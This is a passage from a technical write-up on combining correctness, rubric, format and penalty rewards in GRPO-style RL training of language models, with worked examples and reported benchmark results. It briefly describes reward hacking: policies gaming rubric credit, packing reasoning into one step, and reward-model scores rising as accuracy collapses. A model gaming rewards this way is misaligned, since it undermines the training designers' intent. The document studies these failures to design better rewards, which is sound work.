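The 0 per cent result needs explaining, because dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change how GRPO weighs format against correctness within a group. It only changes how much each group counts. If all four responses in a group are equally correct but only one has the right format, that response gets an advantage of 0.75 without the division and 1.73 with it. If all four have the same format but one is fully correct and three are fully wrong, the correct response gets 4.5 without the division and 1.73 with it.

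Without the division, then, a group that is useful for learning the format gives a signal only a sixth as strong as one that is useful for learning correctness. This may be why the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to unstable training. If the difference in scale is the cause, leaving out the division should do less harm when the rewards have similar ranges, so the result isn't strong evidence against DeepSeek-V3.2's approach.

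The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with rewards for passing tests, running without errors and keeping correct solutions short. Here GDPO mainly helped with the secondary goals. Its pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's on all four benchmarks, while the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

### Separate normalization with a judge's scores

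Programs graded all the rewards in those experiments. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, tested the same idea on rewards from judge models. Their team at Apple trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write image captions with three rewards:

- **Precision** was the share of the caption's statements that were true of the image and referred to something a person could point to in it.
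- **Recall** was the share of the facts in a reference caption that the model's caption covered.
- **Linguistic quality** was the judge's rating of clarity, fluency and coherence.

All three rewards ran from 0 to 1 and had equal weights. With separate normalization, the model's score on DCScore, a benchmark of accuracy and completeness, rose from 43.3 before training to 52.0. Adding the rewards first and running GRPO on the total lowered the score to 38.0, below the untrained model's. Two other captioning benchmarks showed the same pattern.

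Equal ranges therefore didn't make plain addition safe. Plain addition made captions about 25% shorter than the untrained model's, while separate normalization made them about 50% longer. Precision may have varied more than the other rewards and pushed the model towards shorter captions, which contain fewer statements that could be false. This comparison covers only one model, and such a large drop may not be typical.

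Ye and colleagues explain the result mathematically. If training adds the rewards before normalizing, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, given the same competing responses. An accurate but incomplete caption then gets the same advantage as a complete but less accurate one with the same total. Normalizing each reward separately can give those two captions different advantages, but it still produces one number per response, so other pairs of captions will tie instead.

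*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) raises the related objection that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, because it combines them before updating the policy. If two goals require conflicting changes to the model, they can still interfere with each other in the update.

For the four responses, dividing the answer check by 0.5 doubles it, and dividing the rubric score by 0.26 multiplies it by 3.85. Within this group, GDPO therefore ranks the responses as if a perfect rubric score were worth 1.92 times as much as a correct answer, just below the weight of 2 at which training starts to reinforce C.

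### The cost of giving the rubric equal influence

The table compares the advantages under each rule. It leaves out GDPO's batch step, which would divide all four values by the same number.

| Rule | A: correct, rubric 0.5 | B: correct, rubric 0.9 | C: wrong, rubric 0.9 | D: wrong, rubric 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Added first, rubric from 0 to 10 | −0.37 | +1.10 | +0.73 | −1.46 |
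| Added first, rubric from 0 to 1 | +0.58 | +1.24 | −0.41 | −1.40 |
| Normalized separately, equal weights | +0.42 | +1.96 | −0.04 | −2.35 |
| Normalized separately, rubric at half weight | +0.71 | +1.48 | −0.52 | −1.67 |

With separate normalization, training hardly discourages C, because C loses a full point for its wrong answer but gets 0.96 back for its polished explanation. Simple addition on the 0-to-1 scale discouraged C ten times as strongly, because the rubric varied less than the answer check and so had less influence. Separate normalization removes this difference in influence, which may have been useful if the designer considers correctness more important than style.

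The problem is worse when the judge barely distinguishes between the responses. Suppose the rubric scores were 0.86 for A, 0.90 for B and C, and 0.88 for D. These differences could easily be noise, but dividing by their small standard deviation gives them as much influence as the answer check. The sums become −0.51 for A, +1.90 for B, −0.10 for C and −1.30 for D. Training would discourage A, a correct response, more than C, a wrong one, because the judge scored A 0.04 lower. Simple addition would give A +0.96 and C −0.98.

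Fixed statistics avoid this amplification. If the training code always divided the rubric score by 0.26, A would get +0.90 and C would get −0.94 in this second group. An engineer who wants to keep GDPO could instead set a minimum for the standard deviation, so very small differences between scores stay small.

Weights also help, and are easier to interpret after normalization. At half weight, the rubric has half the answer check's influence in every group where both vary, whatever scale the judge uses. In this group, that gives roughly the same balance as simply adding scores on a 0 to 1 scale. However, weights aren't always enough. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs, moderate changes to the weight of an easily earned length reward had little effect on the model's behaviour.

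### Adding the rubric step by step

Separate normalization still gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the tokens in C's sound derivation. Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), a method from Xie and colleagues, keeps the outcome and the rubric separate and also gives different steps different credit.

The policy writes its solution in numbered steps, and the judge links each criterion to the step it concerns. Criteria for standard reasoning and for unusually good ideas add credit, while criteria for common errors subtract it. Each category has a fixed total, so a longer list of criteria doesn't increase the possible reward. The training code adds up the credit for each step, then standardizes it against the credit for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. The result, $\bar{d}_{k,i}$ for step $k$ of rollout $i$, is an offset that applies only to the tokens in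 that step:

$$\hat{A}_{i}^{(t)} = \frac{r_{\text{base},i} - \mu_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}} + \bar{d}_{k,i}$$

Here $t$ is a token in step $k$, and $r_{\text{base},i}$ is the outcome reward, which combines accuracy with a small amount for format.

Suppose the first step of the square-root problem is to derive the quadratic equation. A, B and C do it correctly and D doesn't, so the rubric offset for that step is +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. Leaving aside the format reward, the tokens in C's first step get an advantage of −1 + 0.58 = −0.42 instead of −1, while those in A's get +1.58. Training still discourages C's derivation, but less than it would based on the wrong answer alone. A criterion about the sign error could lower the advantage of the final step without affecting the first.

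Xie and colleagues argue that a rollout can't inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the rubric never enters the outcome reward's mean or standard deviation. This protects the outcome part of the advantage from noise in the judge's scores. But a rollout can still game the rubric to raise the rubric part, which the method scales to the same variance as the outcome part. In a group of eight, the size used in these experiments, the offset for a step can reach +2.65 if only one rollout earns credit for it, which more than outweighs the penalty for a typical wrong answer.

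The method did well on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores for two models, both with extended thinking turned off.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| One rubric-based reward per response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| SRaR | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Keeping the two advantages separate doesn't seem to account for most of the gain over a single rubric-based reward. Xie and colleagues also trained a version that merged correctness and the rubric into one score, then assigned that score to the steps the judge had evaluated. This version averaged 72.06 on the smaller model, 0.47 points below the full method. It was slightly better on three of the six benchmarks, including AIME 2024, where it scored 62.60 against 61.15. The full method's largest leads were on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.

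Replacing the judge model changed the average score more than merging the rewards did. With two other judges, the full method averaged 70.86 and 71.00. The difference of 0.47 between the full method and the merged version is therefore weak evidence for normalizing the rewards separately, especially since the merged version still assigned credit to individual steps.

Removing the normalization of step credit across rollouts lowered the average far more, to 56.76. Without it, responses earned credit for a criterion even when every response met it. The policy learned to put all its reasoning into one long first step, which collected all the credit. Subtracting the mean would have removed this constant reward, so the result mainly shows the value of comparing rollouts with one another, not that the rubric needs the same variance as the outcome reward.

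### When the rewards overlap

Rewards often measure related things. Code has to run before it can pass its tests, and a response with sound reasoning is more likely to have the right answer. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines how such correlations affect GRPO when training adds the rewards before normalizing them.

The variance of the total is the sum of each reward's own variance, plus a term for every pair of rewards:

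$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} \rho_{kl}\,\sigma_k \sigma_l$$

The correlation $\rho_{kl}$ is positive when two rewards tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. GRPO divides by $\sigma$, which positive correlation increases, so the advantages shrink. Hu and colleagues consider this useful because overlapping rewards provide less separate information.

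The adjustment works poorly when the scales differ. For the four responses with the rubric on the 0-to-10 scale, the total variance is 7.5, of which 6.75 is the rubric's own variance. Hu and colleagues give a similar example with three rewards. Two have a correlation of 0.98 but small scales, while the third is only weakly related to them but accounts for 91.1 per cent of the total variance. The divisor therefore hardly reflects the strong correlation.

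CorrGRPO still subtracts the mean from the total reward, but divides the result by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. If a designer accidentally includes the same reward twice, the advantages don't double.

But CorrGRPO can't correct a bad relative weighting of the rewards. It multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, which changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt but leaves the signs and order of the advantages as they were under GRPO. With the rubric on the 0-to-10 scale, the advantages are −0.65 for A, +1.94 for B, +1.30 for C and −2.59 for D. C's wrong answer still gets a positive advantage, which is larger than under GRPO.

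Hu and colleagues tested it on programming with seven rewards, including one each for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and averaged the share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
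| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three of the four sizes, so GDPO's advantage in tool calling doesn't carry over to every set of rewards. Using CorrGRPO's divisor in GDPO's batch step didn't help the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 48.21 per cent with the divisor and 48.88 without it.

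Normalizing rewards separately can count the same judgment twice when the rewards overlap. Suppose a designer splits the rubric for the square-root problem into two scores, one for clarity and one for completeness, and the judge always gives both the same value. GDPO would standardize each score and add both. C's sum would rise from −0.04 to +0.92 and A's would fall from +0.42 to −0.15, so training would again reinforce the wrong answer and discourage the correct one.

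In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Luv Verma (2026) reports a practical failure of this general approach. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with five rewards, which covered the answer's overlap with the reference, its grounding in the search results, the cost of searching, redundant searches and a penalty on actions. Verma normalized each reward within the group before combining them. Verma calls this method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO, although the two share this central step.

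Four versions of separate normalization failed to beat a run that combined the rewards into one number. The basic version failed, and a second, with rewards for search strategy, was unstable. A third ran out of memory at around step 213 without learning anything useful, and a fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma blames the correlations between the rewards. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to give better-grounded answers but also incurs higher costs, so the separately normalized rewards partly cancel out. Separate normalization also dilutes the correctness signal by making it one of several.

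This cancellation arises because thorough searching also increases the cost penalty. Correlation alone wouldn't cause it, because if good answers were also well grounded, both rewards would push the policy in the same direction. The runs don't isolate the cause, since the later versions changed the rewards in other ways and one had a memory failure. The successful run used an extra method to keep the policy exploring and made the secondary rewards depend on correctness. Verma advises keeping that dependence instead of normalizing the secondary rewards alongside correctness.

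## Giving rubric credit only to correct answers

Lowering the rubric's weight reduces the reward a wrong answer gets for polish but doesn't remove it. A gate withholds that reward by counting the rubric score only when the answer is correct. Verma's successful search agent used such a gate. Gates differ mainly in whether the quality of a wrong answer still affects its reward.

### The hard gate

The simplest gate multiplies the rubric score $s$ by the answer check's verdict $c$, which is 1 or 0:

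$$r = c + c \cdot s$$

In the group of four, A earns 1.5, B earns 1.9, and C and D earn nothing. The advantages are +0.75 for A, +1.22 for B and −0.99 for both C and D. B still gets credit for its better explanation, but C no longer does. Raising the rubric's weight can't change this. If a perfect rubric score were worth ten points, A would earn 6, B would earn 10, and C would still earn nothing. With plain addition at that weight, training reinforced C and discouraged A.

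When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages depend only on the rubric scores, as they would under plain addition. If all four responses were correct and kept their rubric scores, the advantages would be −0.58, +0.96, +0.96 and −1.35. Training would discourage two correct solutions because the judge gave the other two higher scores.

A gate depends on the answer check being right. If the check accepts C despite its sign error, C earns 1.9, the same as B. The advantages become +0.22 for A, +0.74 for B and C, and −1.69 for D. With the answer check alone, A, B and C would each get +0.58. The gate therefore makes this mistake more harmful, and training reinforces C more than three times as strongly as A. If the check rejects B, B gets −0.58, as it would without a rubric.

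### A hard gate tested on programming

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a hard gate on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Each response contained reasoning and a program. It earned one point for using the right tags and one if the program passed every test. It could earn up to one more point for the quality of its reasoning, but only if the program passed.

A trained reward model, rather than a judge with a rubric, gave the reasoning score. To train it, the team had a language model write reasoning for coding problems, then write improved versions and deliberately flawed ones. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair. It wasn't a strong grader. On 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that two of the researchers had checked by hand, it chose the sound one 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

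Training with the gated reasoning score still helped. The model averaged 50.4 per cent on the coding benchmarks before training, 54.9 after training on tests and format alone, and 58.5 with the gated score added. It also wrote 23.4 per cent fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, one of those benchmarks. In mathematics, the average on three tests rose from 48.0 to 51.5 per cent, but much of that gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 26.7 to 33.3 per cent, or two more problems out of thirty.

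Fan and colleagues then compared three rules over the first 500 training steps:

- **Direct addition** gave every program its full reasoning score.
- **A soft gate** multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests that the program passed.
- **The hard gate** gave reasoning credit only to programs that passed every test.

The hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench and direct addition did worst. With direct addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly its maximum within 50 steps while the model's coding stopped improving. With the hard gate, the score rose slowly and coding improved with it.

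Format aside, a wrong program couldn't outscore a correct one under any of these rules, because passing the tests earned one point and the reasoning earned at most one. But this wasn't enough, because direct addition still narrowed the gap between correct and wrong programs. When every program in a group failed, the reasoning score alone determined which ones training reinforced.

### Letting partly correct answers open the gate

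Verma prefers a smooth gate. The search agent's answers were short phrases, graded by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words an answer shares with the reference. The agent's other four rewards form one auxiliary sum $a$, in which grounding adds credit and the penalties, including one for malformed tool calls, subtract it. With $f$ as the F1 score, the reward is

$$r = f + f \cdot \text{sigmoid}(f) \cdot a, \qquad \text{sigmoid}(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

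The factor in front of $a$ is 0 when $f$ is 0, 0.311 when $f$ is 0.5, and 0.731 when $f$ is 1. It therefore never reaches 1, and it's close to 0.73 times the F1 score.

Verma argues that a hard gate makes updates unstable near the threshold, whereas a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable. But GRPO and similar methods never differentiate the reward. They estimate how the average reward changes with the policy's weights $\theta$ using this identity, in which $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of response $y$:

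$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]$$

The derivative on the right applies only to the log-probability. The reward is a number that multiplies this derivative, and it can come from a smooth formula, a unit test or a person. F1 changes in jumps because an answer contains a whole number of matching words.

With the smooth gate, an almost correct answer can earn some credit for good conduct, so a group without a perfect answer can still be informative. This benefit requires a graded measure of correctness. With an answer check that returns only 0 or 1, the smooth gate is a hard gate with a rubric weight of 0.731. The advantages for the group of four are then +0.80, +1.18, −0.99 and −0.99, almost the same as before.

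Graded credit also rewards some answers that aren't close to correct. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "Pierre Curie" matches one of the two words and gets an F1 score of 0.5. The gate value is then 0.311, even though the answer names the wrong person.

The evidence doesn't favour a soft gate either. In Verma's tests, the gated reward did better than an ungated sum, and a gate of constant strength did worst of all the versions, but Verma didn't test a hard gate. Fan and colleagues compared hard and soft gates and found that the hard gate did better. However, pass rate may be a poorer guide to how close a program is to correct than word overlap is for a short answer.

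### What happens to penalties behind a gate

In Verma's formula, the gate applies to penalties as well as bonuses. An answer with an F1 score of 0 earns 0 whether the agent searched three times or thirty, so the penalties can't discourage wasteful searching in failed attempts. The tool-call penalties for K2-Horizon's search specialist applied only to correct answers, so failed attempts were exempt there too.

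Large penalties cause a second problem. If $a$ falls below about −1.37, a fully correct answer receives a negative reward, while a completely wrong answer with the same conduct receives zero. An engineer who gates penalties should therefore cap their total.

If every penalty were outside the gate, the rewards in a group where every answer is wrong would differ only in how much the agent searched, and training would favour the attempts that gave up soonest. It seems better to penalise malformed tool calls in every response, because they are faults whether or not the answer is right, and to gate the search penalty, because the amount of searching matters mainly when choosing between successful attempts. Engineers can gate rewards for short responses on correctness for the same reason.

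### Letting the rubric veto the answer

*V-Rubrics* also makes credit for the final answer depend on the rubric. Its rubrics for questions about images include pitfalls, such as common hallucinations. If the judge confirms that a response contains one, the response gets no credit for the positive criteria or for its final answer, even if that answer is correct.

A veto makes sense when the fault is worse than a wrong answer, but it can do harm when the fault is less serious. Suppose the square-root rubric counted it as a pitfall to drop a root without giving a reason. A does this, so its reward becomes 0. If the answer and the rubric have equal weights, B earns 0.95, C earns 0.45 and D earns 0.15. After normalization, A gets −1.07 and C gets +0.17. The model would learn to avoid a correct but terse solution and imitate a wrong but well-explained one.

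A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, because one wrongly flagged pitfall removes a response's entire reward, while a wrong verdict in an ordinary weighted rubric removes only a fraction. The judge in *V-Rubrics* reads the response and the text of each criterion but doesn't see the image, so an error in a written pitfall could remove the reward from every accurate response to that prompt. A designer can limit this risk by reserving vetoes for a few serious faults and asking the judge to quote the offending passage.

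### Keeping only the criteria that predict correctness

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, filter the rubric's criteria instead of gating which responses can earn rubric credit. The policy writes criteria for judging its own reasoning, and a separate, fixed model checks each response against them. A criterion counts only if some responses meet it and others don't, and meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer.

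The reward is +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a score from 0 to 1 for the criteria that count, so correct answers earn between 1 and 2 and wrong ones between −1 and 0. The policy also earns a separate reward for the share of its criteria that count, which encourages it to write new ones once every response meets the old ones.

For the square-root problem, the filter would have this effect:

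| Criterion | Points | Met by | Correlation with a correct answer | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the correct quadratic | 4 | A, B, C | +0.58 | Yes |
| Explains why $x$ can't be negative | 3 | B, C, D | −0.58 | No |
| Shows every step | 2 | B, C | 0 | No |
| Substitutes the result back | 1 | A | +0.58 | Yes |

A meets every remaining criterion and scores 1.0, while B and C score 0.8 and D scores 0. The advantages are +1.05 for A, +0.90 for B, −0.66 for C and −1.29 for D. A now ranks above B because the filter removed both criteria that rewarded a fuller explanation.

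This is partly chance, since four responses are too few to measure a correlation. Even with sixteen, roughly one in five unrelated criteria would pass a threshold of 0.2 by chance. But even with a larger group, the filter would still select for criteria that help predict correct answers. That suits a designer who wants better reasoning as a means to more correct answers, but not one who values clarity for its own sake, because a clear explanation can lead to a wrong answer.

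Sheng and colleagues report that their method generally outperformed training on answers alone in mathematics. But their filter can't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because correctness then doesn't vary, so no criterion can correlate with it.

### Giving process credit only after a factual failure

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, reverse the usual order. Their rubrics contain factual criteria, which cover the final answer and intermediate results, and process criteria, which cover the reasoning. A response that meets every factual criterion earns the full reward of 1, however it got there. Any other response earns its ordinary rubric score $s$ on all the criteria:

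$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every factual criterion is met} \\[4pt] s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reasoning affects the reward only when it contains a factual error. Bi and colleagues chose this rule so that a correct solution wouldn't lose credit for using a method the rubric didn't cover.

Suppose the square-root rubric gains a fifth criterion, worth five points, for the correct final answer. This criterion and the one for the quadratic are the factual criteria. A and B meet both and each earn a reward of 1. C earns 9 of the 15 points, or 0.6, and D earns 3, or 0.2. The advantages are +0.90 for A and B, −0.30 for C and −1.51 for D. The difference between A's explanation and B's has no effect on training, but training penalizes C's near miss much less than D's early mistake.

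The experiments give little evidence that the process criteria matter. Bi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions from several subjects and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks. The average was 52.3 with an answer check, 53.5 with factual criteria alone, and 53.7 with all the criteria, so most of the gain came from partial credit for facts. The full method also had the model revise its best response using the criteria that response had failed, and then trained on the revision. It scored 55.8 with all the criteria and 55.2 with only the factual ones.

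### Confining the judge to bands

HERO, from Tao and colleagues, lets a second grader rank responses on both sides of the correctness line without letting any of them cross it. The method first separates the responses that the answer check accepts from those that it rejects. It then rescales the second grader's scores within each set, a step that the team calls stratified normalization:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the check rejects the answer} \\[10pt] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the check accepts it} \end{cases}$$

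Here $s$ is the response's score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the same set. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the widths of the bands. When both are 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05.

Tao and colleagues used a reward model for $s$, but a rubric score can take its place in the same formula. In the group of four, the rewards are 0.95 for A, 1.05 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.05 for D. The advantages are +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09, close to those from the answer check alone.

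The formula uses only the relative positions of the scores. A and B would earn the same rewards if the judge had given them 0.89 and 0.90, because the lowest score in a set always goes to the bottom of its band and the highest to the top. This makes the judge's scale irrelevant, but it also stretches trivial differences to fill the band.

Right and wrong answers stay separated only if the bands are narrow enough, and the bands touch when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. The team's definition allows values up to 1, at which A would earn 0 and C would earn 1. The team used 0.05 for training problems with easily checked answers, and 0.1 for hard-to-verify problems and for a mixture of the two.

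HERO also multiplies the reward by a weight that is larger for prompts on which the reward model's scores vary more. If $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of those scores for a prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

The constant $k$ controls how quickly the weight rises. The team gives its range as 0.5 to 2 in the description of the method, but as 0.4 to 3 in the list of training settings.

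### How HERO performed

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 maths problems at a time, with eight responses to each. Four tests had answers that a program could check. For two others, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. One was the set of 250 hard-to-verify problems on which the team had measured the graders' error rates, called HardVerify-Math, and the other had about 750 textbook problems. These are the average scores:

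| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Answer check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | Checkable | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easily checked | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Checkable | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Checkable | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

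HERO's lead was largest after training on easily checked problems. It gained much less from hard-to-verify ones, where the answer check accepted few responses and HERO had to rely on the reward model. The way the team chose those problems may also have reduced the gain. It selected problems whose generated solutions failed the check, so some may simply have been too difficult for the model that attempted them.

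On the weaker OctoThinker-8B, HERO beat the better of the two single graders by 2.0 to 5.6 points on the checkable tests. It didn't win every individual test, though. After training on easily checked problems, for instance, it scored 28.4 on HardVerify-Math, below the answer check's 31.6.

A better answer check can provide some of the same benefit. When the team replaced the program with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to judge whether answers were correct, training on easily checked problems gave 58.1 on the checkable tests and 62.5 on the hard-to-verify ones. On the hard-to-verify tests, the program had given 57.1 and HERO 66.3, so the switch to Qwen produced more than half of HERO's gain.

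The team also tried adding the two rewards together. With 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the weight on the answer check, the model averaged 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the checkable tests. At best, a weighted sum did about as well as the answer check alone. Strangely, the model scored lower with 90 per cent of the weight on the check than with all of it. The reward model's raw scores can run into the tens, so if the team didn't rescale them, they could have dominated the sum even at a weight of 10 per cent. A well-scaled sum might therefore still work, though the results are evidence against adding the rewards carelessly.

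### Ranking wrong answers or right ones

To find out where the extra scores helped, Tao and colleagues turned off the reward model's ranking in each band separately. They trained on easily checked problems and reported these results:

| Responses that the reward model ranked | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Right answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
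| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The 73.2 in the last row is HERO's score on HardVerify-Math alone, although the column is labeled "hard-to-verify". HERO scored 59.3 on the textbook problems, and the two scores average to the 66.3 in the main results. Training with the answer check alone scored 61.0 on HardVerify-Math, 12.2 points below HERO.

Ranking only the wrong answers helped more than ranking only the right ones on both measures. On HardVerify-Math the difference was 3.2 points, or eight problems out of 250, and the model answered each problem only once. The sampling error of a single score is about three points, so this difference could be chance. The 11-point gap between ranking both sets and ranking neither is less likely to be.

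Using a reward model with ten times as many parameters didn't help much. The average on the checkable tests rose from 62.0 to 62.8, but the HardVerify-Math score fell from 73.2 to 71.4.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the smaller reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones. In the median group, a right answer had a 92 per cent chance of scoring above a wrong one, though in 13.7 per cent of groups the model did little better than guessing. This test doesn't show whether the model can identify the better of two wrong answers, and the most helpful part of HERO depends on that ability.

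### Why a narrow band may not stay narrow

Suppose A and B both write their answer as $\sqrt{a - 3/4} - 1/2$ and the answer check rejects them. All four responses are now rejected, so under a hard gate they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

With bands at 0.05, the rewards are −0.017 for A, 0.05 for B and C, and −0.05 for D. These differences are small, but GRPO divides them by the rewards' standard deviation, 0.043, so the advantages become −0.58, +0.96, +0.96 and −1.35. The rubric alone would produce the same advantages, and C's wrong answer gets almost as much reinforcement as a correct answer gets from the answer check in an ordinary group.

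A narrower band wouldn't help. At 0.005, the differences and the standard deviation would both be a tenth as large, so the advantages would be the same unless the standard deviation became small enough for the constant $\epsilon$ to matter. The band limits the judge's influence only in groups that contain both accepted and rejected responses. In every other group, the judge's scores alone determine the advantages. A hard gate has the same problem in groups where every answer is correct.

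Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the band narrow. The advantages in the rejected group would then be −0.03 for A, +0.04 for B and C, and −0.06 for D. In the original group, they would range from −0.55 to +0.55, so differences in the judge's scores among rejected answers would have about a tenth as much influence as correctness. Dividing by either the standard deviation or 0.5, whichever is larger, would preserve the same balance.

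Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels HERO's prompt weight, because the weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number. Yet Tao and colleagues found that the weight improved the average on the checkable tests from 60.8 to 62.0 and the HardVerify-Math score from 69.4 to 73.2. Their code may apply the weight after normalization or leave out the division. If it does neither, the improvement must be chance. Anyone copying the method can avoid the cancellation by applying the weight to the advantages instead of the rewards.

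When they trained on easily checked problems, widening the bands from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the average on the checkable tests from 62.0 to 59.4. If the code does divide by the standard deviation, this effect must come from groups with both right and wrong answers, where a wider band gives the judge's scores more influence. In the original group of four, bands of 0.2 would lower A's advantage from +0.90 to +0.56.

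### Choosing between a gate and bands

The main argument for bands is that, under a hard gate, the policy learns nothing from groups in which no answer passes the check, and such groups are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If the check also misses about a third of correct answers, no answer passes in 76 per cent of groups.

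Bands help a wrongly rejected answer less than this suggests. If the check rejects only B, B gets −0.49 with bands at 0.05 and −0.58 with a hard gate. B benefits substantially only when the check rejects every answer in the group, and then C, which is wrong, benefits equally.

In the two main experiments, Fan and colleagues found that giving reasoning credit to failed programs hurt performance, but Tao and colleagues found that ranking wrong answers helped. When HERO ranked only right answers, which is close to a hard gate, it scored 1.7 points below the full method on the checkable tests and 8.0 points below on HardVerify-Math.

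Several differences could explain this. Fan and colleagues gave failed programs up to a full point for reasoning, whereas HERO's bands were narrow, at least in groups with both right and wrong answers. HERO's reward model also scored whole solutions, not just the reasoning, and was fairly good at recognizing correct ones, so when it gave a rejected answer a high score, the answer check was sometimes wrong. Catching these mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking helped even when the training problems had easily checked answers. Neither team tested the other's rule on its own task.

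A hard gate is the safer choice when the answer check is reliable and the policy solves a reasonable share of the problems, because wrong answers then get no reward for polish. Its main drawback is that groups without a correct answer are wasted. Sampling more responses per group reduces this waste. At a 5 per cent success rate, increasing the group size from eight to 64 would leave only 4 per cent of groups without a correct answer, but generating the responses would take eight times as much compute. When correct answers are this rare, Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit for answers, or starting with easier problems.

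Bands are worth trying when most groups fail and the judge can rank wrong answers sensibly. An engineer can test the second condition before training by having people compare pairs of wrong solutions and measuring how often the judge's rankings match theirs. The engineer also needs to stop the division from enlarging the band. Without these precautions, the judge's scores determine what the model learns from the hardest problems, where those scores are least reliable. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, its scores kept rising while accuracy collapsed.

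Programming tasks offer another way to get a signal from failed attempts. Fan and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for passing all the tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for failing to compile. A program assigns these rewards, so a group of failed attempts can still provide a signal without rewarding persuasive reasoning. After 400 steps, the model averaged 24.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench with this reward, 25.3 with the hard gate and 27.1 with both. On the hardest problems, the combination scored 6.9 per cent against 9.7 for the gate alone, so its advantage came from easier ones.

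## Adding format checks

A format check can require reasoning tags, answer boxes, tool-call fields or a header before each step. The other graders often depend on these rules. For example, a strict answer check would mark B, the thorough correct response to the square-root problem, as wrong if it gave its answer in a sentence instead of a box.

A more forgiving parser can score models less accurately. Verma describes an evaluation in which a model's reasoning reached the 512-token limit before the boxed answer, so a fallback rule extracted an intermediate number and the model looked broken. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, extended thinking turned off and only boxed answers accepted, the trained model scored 90.5 per cent and the original model 89.5. Verma's extractor now returns no answer unless the response contains exactly one box.

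A judge can also depend on format. SRaR's judge assigns credit to numbered steps, so the policy has to write a header before each step. The format reward requires these headers and a boxed answer. When Xie and colleagues removed the instruction to write in steps, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on six maths benchmarks fell from 72.53 to 67.85.

### Three places to put the format reward

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and $f$ be 1 for a valid format, with 0 otherwise. A designer can add a small format term, make format a precondition for all other credit, or subtract a penalty for violations:

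$$r_{\text{added}} = 0.9c + 0.1f, \qquad r_{\text{precondition}} = f \cdot c, \qquad r_{\text{penalty}} = c - 0.1(1 - f)$$

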